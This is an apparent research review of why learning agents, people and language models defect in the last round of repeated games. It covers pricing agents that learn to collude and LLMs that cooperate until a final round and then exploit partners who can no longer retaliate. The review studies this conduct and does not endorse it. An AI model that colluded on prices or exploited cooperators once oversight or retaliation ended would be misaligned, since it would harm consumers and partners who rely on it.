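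Under the exploration rule in this proof, an agent tries an action less often the worse it looks. If the punishment payoff is close to the sucker's payoff, cooperation looks only slightly worse than defection, and a joint attempt at cooperation can then be the more likely of the two events. This requires the reward to exceed the punishment by more than twice the amount by which the punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides of this inequality equal 2, so the game in this report lies exactly on the boundary. When cooperation wins, neither agent is playing a best reply, so learning from points need not lead to equilibrium, even when the only equilibrium is to defect.

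Agents that remember both players' previous moves can support cooperation by retaliating against defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against its own copy can move from constant defection to a policy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The proof requires optimistic starting values, which overestimate what cooperation will earn and so lead the agent to try it.

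Pavlov also requires the discount factor to exceed (temptation − reward) / (reward − punishment). For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that ratio is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Defecting against Pavlov gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, when both players defect before returning to cooperation, so any discounting makes the defection worthwhile. Bertrand and colleagues also note that a Q-learner playing its own copy cannot settle on tit-for-tat. The stable policies are constant defection, Pavlov and grim trigger, so a designer has to supply the patient tit-for-tat partner in the worked example.

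*Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports the Pavlov pattern between two separate learners when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high. Otherwise both agents ended in constant defection. In the simulations in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023), cooperation depended on payoffs, discounting and the learning rate, and the more often the agents moved at random, the stronger the incentives had to be for cooperation to appear. These games have no last round, so none of the agents could show endgame defection.

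### Two sellers and a fixed last day

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, studied learners in a game that does end. Their agents are two sellers, modelled on airlines that offer seats on the same route until departure. Each episode, or complete play of the game, lasts 20 steps. At each step, both sellers simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. Customers divide between them according to price, and some buy nothing. Each seller starts with 8,800 units to sell, or 440 per step.

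If each seller maximises its own profit, both charge 1.693. If they maximised their joint profit, both would charge 1.925 and earn roughly a tenth more. Keeping prices high therefore counts as cooperation, and undercutting counts as defection. Backward induction again leads to competition at every step.

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of sellers with each of two algorithms, a deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. PPO raises the probability of actions that earned more than expected, in small steps, and keeps no Q-values. They measured success with a collusion index, which is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the joint maximum. Over the last tenth of training, the index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN.

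Under both algorithms, the sellers first learned to compete. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the heavy exploration at the start, since competing is the best reply to a rival that sets prices at random. As exploration declined and the rivals became predictable, prices rose together and then levelled off. The sellers moved from competition towards cooperation, whereas players in a textbook case of unravelling begin with full cooperation and lose it from the last round backwards.

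In a test episode after training, both DQN sellers started with fairly low prices, raised them gradually and cut them near the end. Friedrich and colleagues infer that the agents can learn that nobody can punish a late defection, but do not complete the backward induction. They suggest that random exploration is unlikely to discover the whole argument.

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether punishment kept prices high by forcing one seller to cut its price at step 1 or step 9. The rival responded with a small cut of its own, and both soon returned to their earlier prices. The rival's cut was enough to cancel the deviating seller's gain, so that seller broke even over the whole episode, while the rival lost about 0.2 per cent of its profit. The researchers also mapped how a trained seller replies to every combination of previous prices. In the middle of an episode, a seller that had just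 cut its price raised it again, as if to restore cooperation. Near the end, it cut further and punished the rival's cuts more strongly.

These tests support half of the inference. They show that a price cut in mid-episode is unprofitable and that the sellers behave differently when little time remains. But both forced cuts came in the first half of the episode, so they do not show what a cut at step 18 would have earned. The price could also fall at the last step without an agent having learned anything about punishment, because the target for that step contains no future profit and undercutting gives the higher immediate profit. The reply maps also look competitive at the start of the episode, which a lack of time to punish cannot explain, since more time remains then than at any other point. The low prices at both ends may partly be left over from the early competitive phase of training,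 because cooperation never reached those steps as it rose.

Sellers might also lower their prices near the end to clear unsold stock, regardless of how the rival would respond. A seller that charges the joint optimum throughout sells 365 units a step and has 1,500 left at departure, when they become worthless. Friedrich and colleagues removed this motive by training more DQN pairs with no limit on stock. Those sellers still lowered their prices near the end, so clearing stock is not the main cause. They also charged high prices from the first step and reacted more strongly to forced cuts. This result fits the punishment account better than the main experiment does, because the sellers no longer start with competitive prices.

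The explanation for the incomplete induction is less convincing. The worked example shows that agents can unravel without discovering an argument for doing so. If the DQN sellers were unravelling slowly, longer training should reduce their collusion, starting from the end of the episode. Instead, their collusion levelled off and did not grow further with extended training, and without stock limits it was still rising when training ended. Neither pattern looks like slow unravelling, but the index averages over all 20 steps, so rising prices early in the episode could hide slowly falling prices near the end. Price curves from successive stages of training would show whether the point of collapse moves.

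Details of the DQN training suggest why it might stand still. A DQN agent learns from a store of past experience, which here held 200,000 entries. If each entry is one step, the store covers 10,000 episodes, so a rival's recent change of behaviour makes up only a small part of it. Agents with larger stores colluded more, and Friedrich and colleagues suggest this is because a single undercut is then less likely to enter the next update. By the end of training the agents also explored in only 1.5 per cent of their moves, so they had few chances to test an earlier cut. By contrast, when the researchers trained PPO sellers on many episodes in parallel, which made the learning targets noisier, the sellers competed throughout the episode.

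### Longer episodes, and sellers that did not defect at the end

Longer episodes raised the collusion index under both algorithms, although the two DQN sellers' prices then matched each other less reliably. Friedrich and colleagues had predicted the increase because more steps give more opportunities to punish. But the index would also rise if sellers competed only in the last few steps, since those steps make up a smaller share of a longer episode. Suppose sellers always compete in the last three steps, with an index of zero, and reach 0.3 in all the others. A 10-step episode then averages 0.21 and a 40-step episode about 0.28, even though the sellers behave the same way before the end. Comparing the same early steps across episodes of different lengths would separate the two explanations.

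The PPO sellers behaved quite differently in the same game. They started at highly collusive prices, undercut each other gradually and still had collusive prices when the episode ended. They hardly punished deviations. After a rival's cut they tended to reset the price, and Friedrich and colleagues describe the pattern as a slow price war that both sides accept. So the fixed end did not by itself produce a late collapse, even though a price cut at the last step would have gone unpunished here too. Hiding the time step reduced overall collusion only slightly under either algorithm.

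The algorithms differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. One possible reason is that the DQN sellers had more experience of the last step, since each DQN pair trained for 50,000 episodes and each PPO pair for only 1,000. In the worked example, an agent with only two actions and a table of learned values needed about 180 games to discover that it earned more by defecting in round ten. PPO sellers, with fifteen prices to choose from, may not have trained for long enough to discover this. They earned more than the DQN sellers because they did not defect in the last steps.

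A pricing game also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that defection is a matter of degree. A seller can undercut by one price level or by ten, and the best price depends on what the rival charges, so there is no single round in which defection first occurs. The published price curves are averages over many pairs of sellers, so a smooth decline over the last few steps could come from pairs that each drop sharply but at different steps.

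## What people do when they know the last round

People in laboratory experiments learn about a last round from far fewer games than artificial agents do. The sellers in the pricing study trained for 1,000 or 50,000 episodes, whereas the participants in the experiments below mostly played 20 or 30 games and understood the instructions before they started. Human play is nevertheless the best-studied case of learning about an endgame, and researchers use it as a benchmark for artificial agents. For example, *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often reinforcement learning algorithms and people cooperate in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

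### Twenty-five games of ten rounds

The classic experiment on games with a known last round is Selten and Stoecker's *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986). A supergame is one complete repeated game, here of ten rounds. Each participant played 25 of them and changed partners after each one. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary, players came to cooperate until one defected, after which both defected to the end. This pattern appeared in 17.8 per cent of the first five games and 95.6 per cent of the last five.

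Players also came to plan their first defection for an earlier round. The average plan was round 9.2 in the thirteenth game and round 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, a shift of about one round every seven games. If a partner defected first, the player's moves did not show the plan, so Selten and Stoecker relied on written comments or inferred the plan from the player's expectations and past behaviour. They could do this for only some of the players, and for a different set in each game, so Embrey and colleagues caution that the changing sample may account for some of the shift.

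Selten and Stoecker explained the shift with a simple learning model. Each player starts a game with a plan for when to defect for the first time, and may adjust that plan by one round afterwards. Players may move it earlier if their partner defected first or in the same round, and later if they defected first, because their partner was still cooperating at that point.

Suppose that Ann and Ben play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ann plans to defect from round nine and Ben from round eight. Both earn 21 points in the first seven rounds. Ben then defects in round eight, Ann follows in round nine, and Ben finishes with 28 points to Ann's 23. Suppose also that players in Ann's position move their plan one round earlier with probability 0.5, and players in Ben's position move theirs one round later with probability 0.2. For the next game, Ann's planned round averages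 8.5 and Ben's averages 8.2, so the average of the two falls from 8.5 to 8.35. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would rise to 8.65.

Neither player needs to reason backwards from round ten. Ann sees exactly when Ben defected, but Ben never finds out how long Ann would have kept cooperating. If he moves his planned defection to round nine and meets a player like Ann again, he will earn 26 points instead of 28. Such mistakes slow unravelling and could stop it. Selten and Stoecker left open whether more experience would eventually lead to defection in every round.

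### Two kinds of learning at once

Other experiments seemed to show the opposite trend. In Andreoni and Miller's study, which also used ten-round games, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. To find out why, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from five experiments with 340 participants. Cooperation in round one increased with experience in all the ten-round games. In the two experiments where participants played 20 ten-round games, cooperation in the last round fell to 7 per cent and zero.

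Embrey and colleagues attribute the conflicting trends to players learning both to make fewer early mistakes and to plan to defect sooner. Players settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a planned round or until someone defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. Across the five experiments, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 52 per cent in the first game to 79 per cent in the last.

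The researchers then ran their own experiment with students at New York University, who played up to 30 games of a known length, either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. With the "easy" payoffs, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. With the "difficult" payoffs, these were 87 and 5. In the table, each pair of figures compares games 1–15 with games 16–30.

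| Payoffs and horizon | Belief needed to cooperate | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in the last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% | 1.5, then 1.3 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% | 1.9, then 1.7 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% | 2.8, then 3.1 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% | 5.3, then 5.3 |

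The second column comes from a simplified choice between two plans, grim trigger and permanent defection. Grim trigger earns more on average if the probability that the partner also plays it exceeds

ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

where H is the number of rounds, g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both g and ℓ are measured in units of the difference between the reward and punishment payoffs. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give g = 1 and ℓ = 1/2, so in a ten-round game a player needs to believe only that 1 partner in 17 plays grim trigger.

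People cooperate more in longer games, and a common explanation is that they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. This calculation offers another explanation, that a longer game makes cooperation more valuable while a conditional cooperator still risks only one round of exploitation. Embrey and colleagues separated the two explanations by choosing payoffs that require the same belief, 41 per cent, in the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game. Cooperation in round one did not differ significantly between the two games, which favours the explanation based on value. But with only three sessions of each, the test could have missed a moderate difference. In the later games, cooperation was 12 percentage points higher in the longer game, as the backward-reasoning explanation predicts.

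### How far unravelling goes

Unravelling was clearest in the easy eight-round game. Cooperation in round eight soon fell towards zero. In round seven it rose briefly before declining, and in round six it rose further and for longer before declining. Among rounds after the first, the one in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier every ten games. Cooperation in round one was still close to 90 per cent when the experiment ended.

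To estimate the effect of more practice, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the model, players update their beliefs about which strategies others use and tend to choose strategies that do well against them. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation in round one could remain above 80 per cent even after long experience. By the thousandth game, cooperation had fallen to 20 per cent in round four and 1 per cent in round eight. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent.

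The payoffs accounted for most of this difference. The researchers simulated how participants from the easy eight-round game would play with the difficult payoffs, keeping their initial beliefs and learning habits unchanged. Cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games. With the easy payoffs, a player who defected a round or two later than optimal lost little and therefore had little reason to change. This means the same learner's cooperation can unravel quickly in one game and barely at all in another, so a slow decline is weak evidence of a cooperative disposition.

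Simulating 1,000 games from 30 games of data is a long extrapolation, but one experiment has tested play over hundreds of games. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) describes how 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary, the first defection initially came earlier from game to game, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a good deal. But in Embrey and colleagues' simulations, removing the most cooperative players had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation unravelled. Persistent cooperators may therefore matter more over hundreds of games than the simulations imply.

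Two other experiments in Embrey and colleagues' review indicate how people learn to defect earlier. Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two play and recorded their discussions. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, but did not consider that their opponents might be planning the same. Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) made the payoffs random without changing their averages. Players learned more slowly both to cooperate early in the game and to defect late. Random payoffs make it harder to tell which action earns more, so one would expect this result if players learned partly from the points they received, as a Q-learner does.

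A comparison between people and artificial agents also depends on how much practice the people have had. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation averaged 48 per cent in the first game, 61 per cent in the eighth and 52 per cent in the thirtieth. A language model that plays a single game is best compared with people in their first game. An agent trained on thousands of games has had far more practice than anyone in these experiments.

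### No future, or no trust in the partner

In ordinary games both players move at the same time, so researchers cannot tell whether a player defects in the last round because no rounds follow or because she expects her partner to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated the two motives by having one player move first and the other respond.

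The game could end at random after any round. Before each round, the players made one choice in case the game continued and another in case this round was the last. The second mover made each choice twice, once in case the first mover cooperated and once in case the first mover defected, so she made four choices. The players then learned whether the round had been the last and saw their partner's choice for that case only.

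The second mover's replies to cooperation are the most informative choices because she doesn't have to guess what her partner will do. If she returns cooperation when the game will continue but defects when it will end, her cooperation must depend on the prospect of future rounds. Reuben and Suetens call this strategy reputation building. A strong reciprocator returns cooperation in both cases. The researchers set the chance of another round too low to sustain cooperation between players who are rational, selfish and know this about each other, just as in a game with a known horizon. A selfish player could still have reason to build a reputation if she thought her partner might be a strong reciprocator, much as in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues.

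The experiment had 180 participants at Tilburg University. Most of the cooperation was strategic, and people tended to keep the same type of strategy from round to round. Asking players what they would do in a last round might have given them the idea of defecting there, so Reuben and Suetens included control groups that made no conditional choices. They found no difference in behaviour.

Knowing that no round would follow changed how most cooperators in this game responded to the same cooperative move. That supports the cue explanation, at least for people. But it did not change how strong reciprocators behaved, and people mostly kept to one type of strategy, so the cue alone cannot explain who defects. The experiment also provides little evidence about unravelling, because the players had no fixed last round to anticipate.

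### Guessing the last round

People sometimes defect late even if nobody has told them when the game will end. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), 100 students played 24 games of random length against a computer. The students knew that it played grim trigger, and the screen showed its next move and the probability of another round, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across games. They therefore had no reason to worry about what the computer would do, and probably little reason to be kind to it.

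With the payoffs used, cooperation earned more on average if the probability of another round was above 0.5. Because this probability stayed constant within a game, a player who had reason to cooperate in round one had the same reason in round four. At a probability of 0.67, continued cooperation was worth 227 points on average and defecting was worth 181, in every round.

Even so, cooperation declined as games went on. After adjusting for the probability of continuing and for earlier defections, Duffy and colleagues estimated that it was 12 percentage points lower in round three than in round one, and about 18 points lower in round four. They suggest that some students were "sniping", a term borrowed from auctions, by trying to time their defection to the last round, when the computer could no longer retaliate. A student who guessed every ending correctly would have earned 4,680 points,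 compared with 4,050 for the best plan without foresight. But the students couldn't know when a game would end, and Duffy and colleagues compare sniping to the gambler's fallacy, in this case the mistaken belief that a game becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts.

The decline doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the game. Among the 44 students who scored above four out of seven on a cognitive reflection test, cooperation was 21 percentage points lower in round three and 29 lower in round four than in round one. The other students' cooperation did not fall significantly. Low scorers were more likely to make the mistake of cooperating after they had triggered the computer's permanent defection. This can only lose points, yet 52 of the 100 students did it at least once.

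The evidence from this first study is thin, however, because only six of the 24 games reached round three and four reached round four. The current version, *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), adds a sample of online workers and a group of students who played longer games. The researchers now call the behaviour "end-timing" and report it in all three samples. End-timing became more common with experience, while cooperating after triggering permanent defection became rarer. They did not predict end-timing in their preregistration, but finding it in three samples makes it less likely to be a chance result.

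Normann and Wallace saw no comparable fall in cooperation in the last three rounds of their games with random horizons. Players may still have timed their defections to when they expected the game to end, since different guesses would spread those defections over the game instead of concentrating them in the last rounds. Cooperation can therefore decline gradually under a random horizon even though the stated risk of ending never changes. In games between people, such a decline could also come from fear that the partner is about to defect, which the computer opponent rules out.

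## The case that late defection is a learned disposition

Two language models given the same prompt and the same history can make opposite choices in the last round. The difference must then come from their training. If training gave each model a tendency to defect late, or not to, that tendency should persist when the payoffs, the opponent or the names of the actions change, and it may shift when a developer trains a new version. Affonso's study of 25 language models provides evidence on both predictions.

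### The same prompt for every model

The models came from seven developers and played 38 games, ten of which Affonso classes as cooperation games. Four of the ten are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, with temptation payoffs from 4 to 7. The others include public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot.

Every prompt described the rules, listed all earlier moves and asked for a choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, neutral letters such as J and F stood for the two actions, and the software randomised the letters and their order. The rules gave the total number of rounds, and a line such as "This is round 1 of 10" gave the current round.

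Nine frontier models played each game once against each of several fixed strategies. The prisoner's dilemma had thirteen such strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, permanent defection and random play. The other sixteen models, most of them cheaper, also played against each other and themselves, with five games per pairing. The table shows some of the models' cooperation rates, in per cent, across all the cooperation games.

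| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Final-round drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 56.9 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100 | 69.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | −8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 68.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 32.2 | −28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 0.0 | −54.1 |
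| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 0.0 | −30.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 47.1 | 1.5 | −45.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

Affonso distinguishes three types of model. Terminal cooperators, such as Opus 4.6, cooperate more than half the time in round ten, and Affonso suggests that they treat cooperation as valuable in itself. Strategic exploiters, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate more than half the time in round nine but less than 10 per cent of the time in round ten. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than 20 per cent of the time in every round.

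Three models in the table fit none of these types. GPT-4.1's cooperation collapsed in round ten much as Gemini 3 Pro's did, but its cooperation rate in round nine was just under 50 per cent. A model's round-nine rate depends partly on how many of its opponents had already defected, so a model could change type if it met different opponents. The size of the final-round drop describes these models better than the three labels.

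Gemini 3 Pro defected in round ten of all 61 games, regardless of the payoffs, the opponent or the letters used to label the actions. In 33 of those games it had still been cooperating in round nine. A disposition should be this consistent across inputs. Affonso compares the pattern to reputation building in the model of Kreps and colleagues, but a player facing fixed programs such as tit-for-tat does not need a theory of reputation to defect only in the last round.

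### Changes from one model version to the next

Cooperation also changed greatly between generations of models. Averaged over all rounds, it fell from 50.3 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini. It rose from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, so it may reflect model size as well as generation. Among the Nano models alone, cooperation fell about tenfold, from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent.

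The trends are less regular among larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. However, the endgame pattern appeared across developers, since an OpenAI model and two Google models all stopped cooperating almost completely in round ten.

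These averages show that training affects cooperation in general, and a comparison of two Anthropic models isolates the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated at almost the same rate in round nine (61 and 59 per cent), but in round ten Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in only 28 of 87 games and Sonnet 4.6 in 53 of 90. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if both models had the same underlying rate. They received the same kind of prompt and faced the same fixed strategies, so the difference probably comes from a change between the two versions. This is the clearest sign in the study that training can alter behaviour in the last round while leaving earlier rounds much the same, though it is not known which part of the training made the difference.

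### A tendency to do what?

The different responses to identical prompts show that the models differ, but not what the difference is. Every prompt in the study stated the horizon. Gemini 3 Pro may tend to defect whenever a prompt announces the last round, or after many rounds whether or not the last one is announced. Either tendency would produce zero cooperation in round ten. Only an experiment that removes or changes the stated horizon can separate them, and Affonso did not run one. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's hidden-horizon games, cooperation remained high through the last round, but those games involved a different set of models.

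Models can therefore differ from one another and still be responding to a cue. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini was quick to switch to defection in a tournament with a 75 per cent chance of termination, while OpenAI's model was much less likely to defect under any conditions. Training could have given each model its own way of responding to the horizon, in which case Affonso's comparison supports the disposition and cue explanations equally.

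The name "terminal cooperator" also needs some care. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from 100 to 70.8 per cent in round two, which was most of its decline over the ten rounds, and its opponents' opening moves can explain this fall. Of the thirteen fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, three open by defecting and one chooses at random. A tit-for-tat player facing all thirteen equally often would drop to about 73 per cent in round two. The match is only approximate because the other cooperation games used other opponents.

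Opus 4.6's cooperation then fell again, from 72 per cent in round seven to 56 per cent in round nine, before levelling off. The final-round drop does not include this second decline. If the model began to defect against cooperative partners in round eight, it was showing endgame defection two rounds earlier than Gemini 3 Pro, but it may only have been responding to its opponents' defections. The published rates cannot distinguish these explanations because they pool all opponents. Rates for games in which both sides had cooperated through round seven would show which is correct.

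Affonso concedes that the terminal cooperators may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these games. That possibility matters more for the early rounds than for round ten, where a player will defect if it notices that no round follows and prefers more points. A model that cooperates in round ten has either overlooked that the game is ending or is pursuing something other than its own score. The sample prompt in the paper lists the points for each outcome but does not tell the model to maximise them, so a model could understand the game perfectly and still cooperate in round ten.

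Some evidence suggests that weak strategic reasoning is not the main reason for cooperation. Affonso compared three pairs of models, with one model in each pair writing out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning model scored higher on games of strategic depth in every pair. Yet overall cooperation was nearly the same in both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8 and 39.3 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5 and 26.5 per cent), and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than V3. These figures cover all rounds, so they don't show whether reasoning made defection in round ten more common.

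The models' written explanations changed along with their choices. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to terms about strategy and defection. Anthropic's models wrote about fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. This wording fits the motives Affonso proposes, but a model that defects for any reason is likely to write about defection.

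Pooling ten different games also makes the figure of 57 per cent harder to interpret. In the commons dilemma, two players each take up to 50 units from a stock of 100, and both get nothing if they take more than 70 in total. Taking the maximum is not always the better choice, even in the last round, so a low harvest may reflect caution instead of goodwill. The figure would be better evidence about cooperation as a value if it came from the prisoner's dilemma alone.

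### How many games stand behind the zero

Affonso's note on the endgame analysis reports between 7 and 20 games per model, so the results for any single model would be weak evidence. If Gemini 3 Pro had defected in the last round of all seven of its games, its true cooperation rate in that round could still be as high as 35 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval).

But the note conflicts with the rest of the paper. Twenty games for each of 25 models would make only 500, whereas the analysis covers 7,668. The game counts in Affonso's table of cooperation rates add up to 7,668, including 72 for Opus 4.6 and 61 for Gemini 3 Pro. The percentages also fit these counts. Opus 4.6's 56.9 per cent in round ten is 41 games out of 72, and no number of games out of seven gives that figure.

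With 61 games, the upper limit for Gemini 3 Pro falls to about 6 per cent. For the 33 games in which it was still cooperating in round nine, the limit is about 10 per cent. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 45 to 68 per cent, so the model may not meet its type's requirement of cooperating more than half the time in the last round. The contrast between the two models holds either way. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because games against the same few programs are not fully independent.

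### Changing the training and keeping the prompt

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, came closer than Affonso to varying only the training. Teo used one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each size exists as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow instructions.

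The models played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens on every token contributed, while the group gained overall. Teo also varied the randomness of the models' answers, the numerical precision of their parameters and the framing of the prompt, making 360 combinations in all.

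Instruction-tuned models contributed more than base models in the first round, and no other setting affected first-round contributions as much. But instruction tuning did not make contributions collapse at the end. They stayed level or rose in nearly all combinations of settings, whereas they fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data Teo used for comparison. Even when the prompt explicitly marked the final round, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model contributed its usual amount at every level of randomness but one. Teo treats that exception as noise because it did not recur.

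This result supports part of the disposition explanation, because instruction tuning changed how much models of the same family cooperated under the same prompt. But it increased cooperation at the start and produced no defection at the end, so instruction tuning is not enough to create endgame defection, at least in these models.

Teo suggests that larger models may acquire backward induction, which would reconcile the result with Affonso's. But last-round defection requires no backward induction, so if size explains the difference, smaller models must fail at something simpler, such as connecting the words "final round" with the loss of any future benefit from contributing. The two studies also used different games and model families, so size may not be the reason. Teo's paper is a single-author working draft, and nobody has yet repeated the test on larger models in the same family.

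### Training language models on the dilemma itself

The most direct way to test whether training can create a disposition is to train a language model on rewards from the game. Piche and colleagues did this with several open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. In the latest version of their paper, the ordinary training method is a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method like PPO.

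The model plays a group of ten-round games against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. For each move, the software adds up the discounted points from that round to the end of the game, then subtracts the average of the same sum in the other games of the group. The result is the move's advantage. The update makes the words the model wrote in that round more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

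Suppose both players cooperate in every round of every game in the group, except that the first player defects in round ten of one game. That player earns 5 points in the round instead of 3, so the advantage is +2, and the update makes defection in round ten more likely. No later loss offsets the gain, because the sum of points stops at round ten.

In practice, models trained with GRPO also defected before the last round, and they ended in mutual defection. They also defected in two games where players divide items that one player may value ten times as highly as the other. Cooperating in these games means leaving the items to the player who values them more, but the trained models claimed everything for themselves.

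Piche and colleagues then added a second term to the update, a method called Advantage Alignment. The credit for a move in round t becomes

Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

where A is the player's own advantage, B is the partner's, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. The bracket is positive if the player's earlier rounds went better than average. In that case the term rewards moves that help the partner. If the earlier rounds went badly, it rewards moves that hurt the partner. The method thus builds reciprocity into training, and in the prisoner's dilemma the models learned to play tit-for-tat. They earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with copies of themselves and lost only the first round to a permanent defector.

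Setting β to zero turns the method back into GRPO. When Piche and colleagues did this in three training runs, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged, the models failed to learn cooperation. This comparison has the control that Affonso's lacks, because a known change in training led to opposite behaviour in the same game. However, in the negotiation game with messages, two of eight runs with Advantage Alignment ended in permanent defection. The researchers report that the unsuccessful runs eventually developed a numerical mismatch that degraded the models' language, so some of the failures may be technical.

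The formula also gives a rough idea of what Advantage Alignment does in the last round. For the same lone defection in round ten, with the prisoner's dilemma settings (β = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all points divided by 5), the player's own advantage is +0.4 and the partner's is −0.6. The bracket comes to about 1.45, because the discounted gain from round ten also counts towards the advantage of every earlier round. The new term is then about −0.39, and the total credit is about +0.01. In this simplified case, Advantage Alignment cancels almost all of the pressure to defect in the last round but creates no pressure to cooperate.

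Piche and colleagues published average rewards and sample transcripts but no round-by-round cooperation rates, so it is unknown whether the trained models defected in round ten. They explain in a footnote that the ten-round games stand in for games with no fixed end. They tried both fixed and random lengths, found "no empirical difference" and chose fixed lengths to save computation.

This finding does not rule out endgame defection. Models that defect in every round will do so whether the length is fixed or random. In cooperative models, averaging rewards across rounds could easily hide an endgame effect. If each player defected in round ten in three games out of ten and cooperated otherwise, the average reward would fall only from 3 points a round to 2.96. Even if both always defected in the last round, it would still be 2.8. The models may also have had no clear signal that the game was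 about to end. The published prompt for one of the negotiation games refers to multiple rounds but does not include the number, so a model would have to learn the length from experience and count the earlier rounds in its context.

GRPO produced general defection rather than endgame defection, so another experiment in the same paper is a better place to look. Piche and colleagues fixed the parameters of an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and used the ordinary method to train a new opponent against it. The opponent learned to cooperate, and the researchers explain that cooperation is the best reply to a player resembling tit-for-tat. In a game of fixed length, though, the best reply includes defecting in the last round. The opponent's cooperation rate in each round would show whether it learned to do this during training.

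## The case that late defection is a response to a visible horizon

A language model's parameters do not change while it plays. When Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in round nine of Affonso's games and defected in round ten, the same network produced both moves, so something in the input must have caused the switch. The history was one round longer and the prompt now gave the round as 10 of 10, but nothing else in the input was new. According to the cue explanation, the model defected because the prompt showed that this was the last round. If an experimenter deleted that information, or changed the stated total from ten rounds to twelve, the same model should keep cooperating in round ten.

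On this view, the model must still have learned in training what to do with such an announcement, but an experimenter could switch late defection on and off by editing one sentence. People behave in much the same way. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, most of those who returned a partner's cooperation did so only if the game was going to continue.

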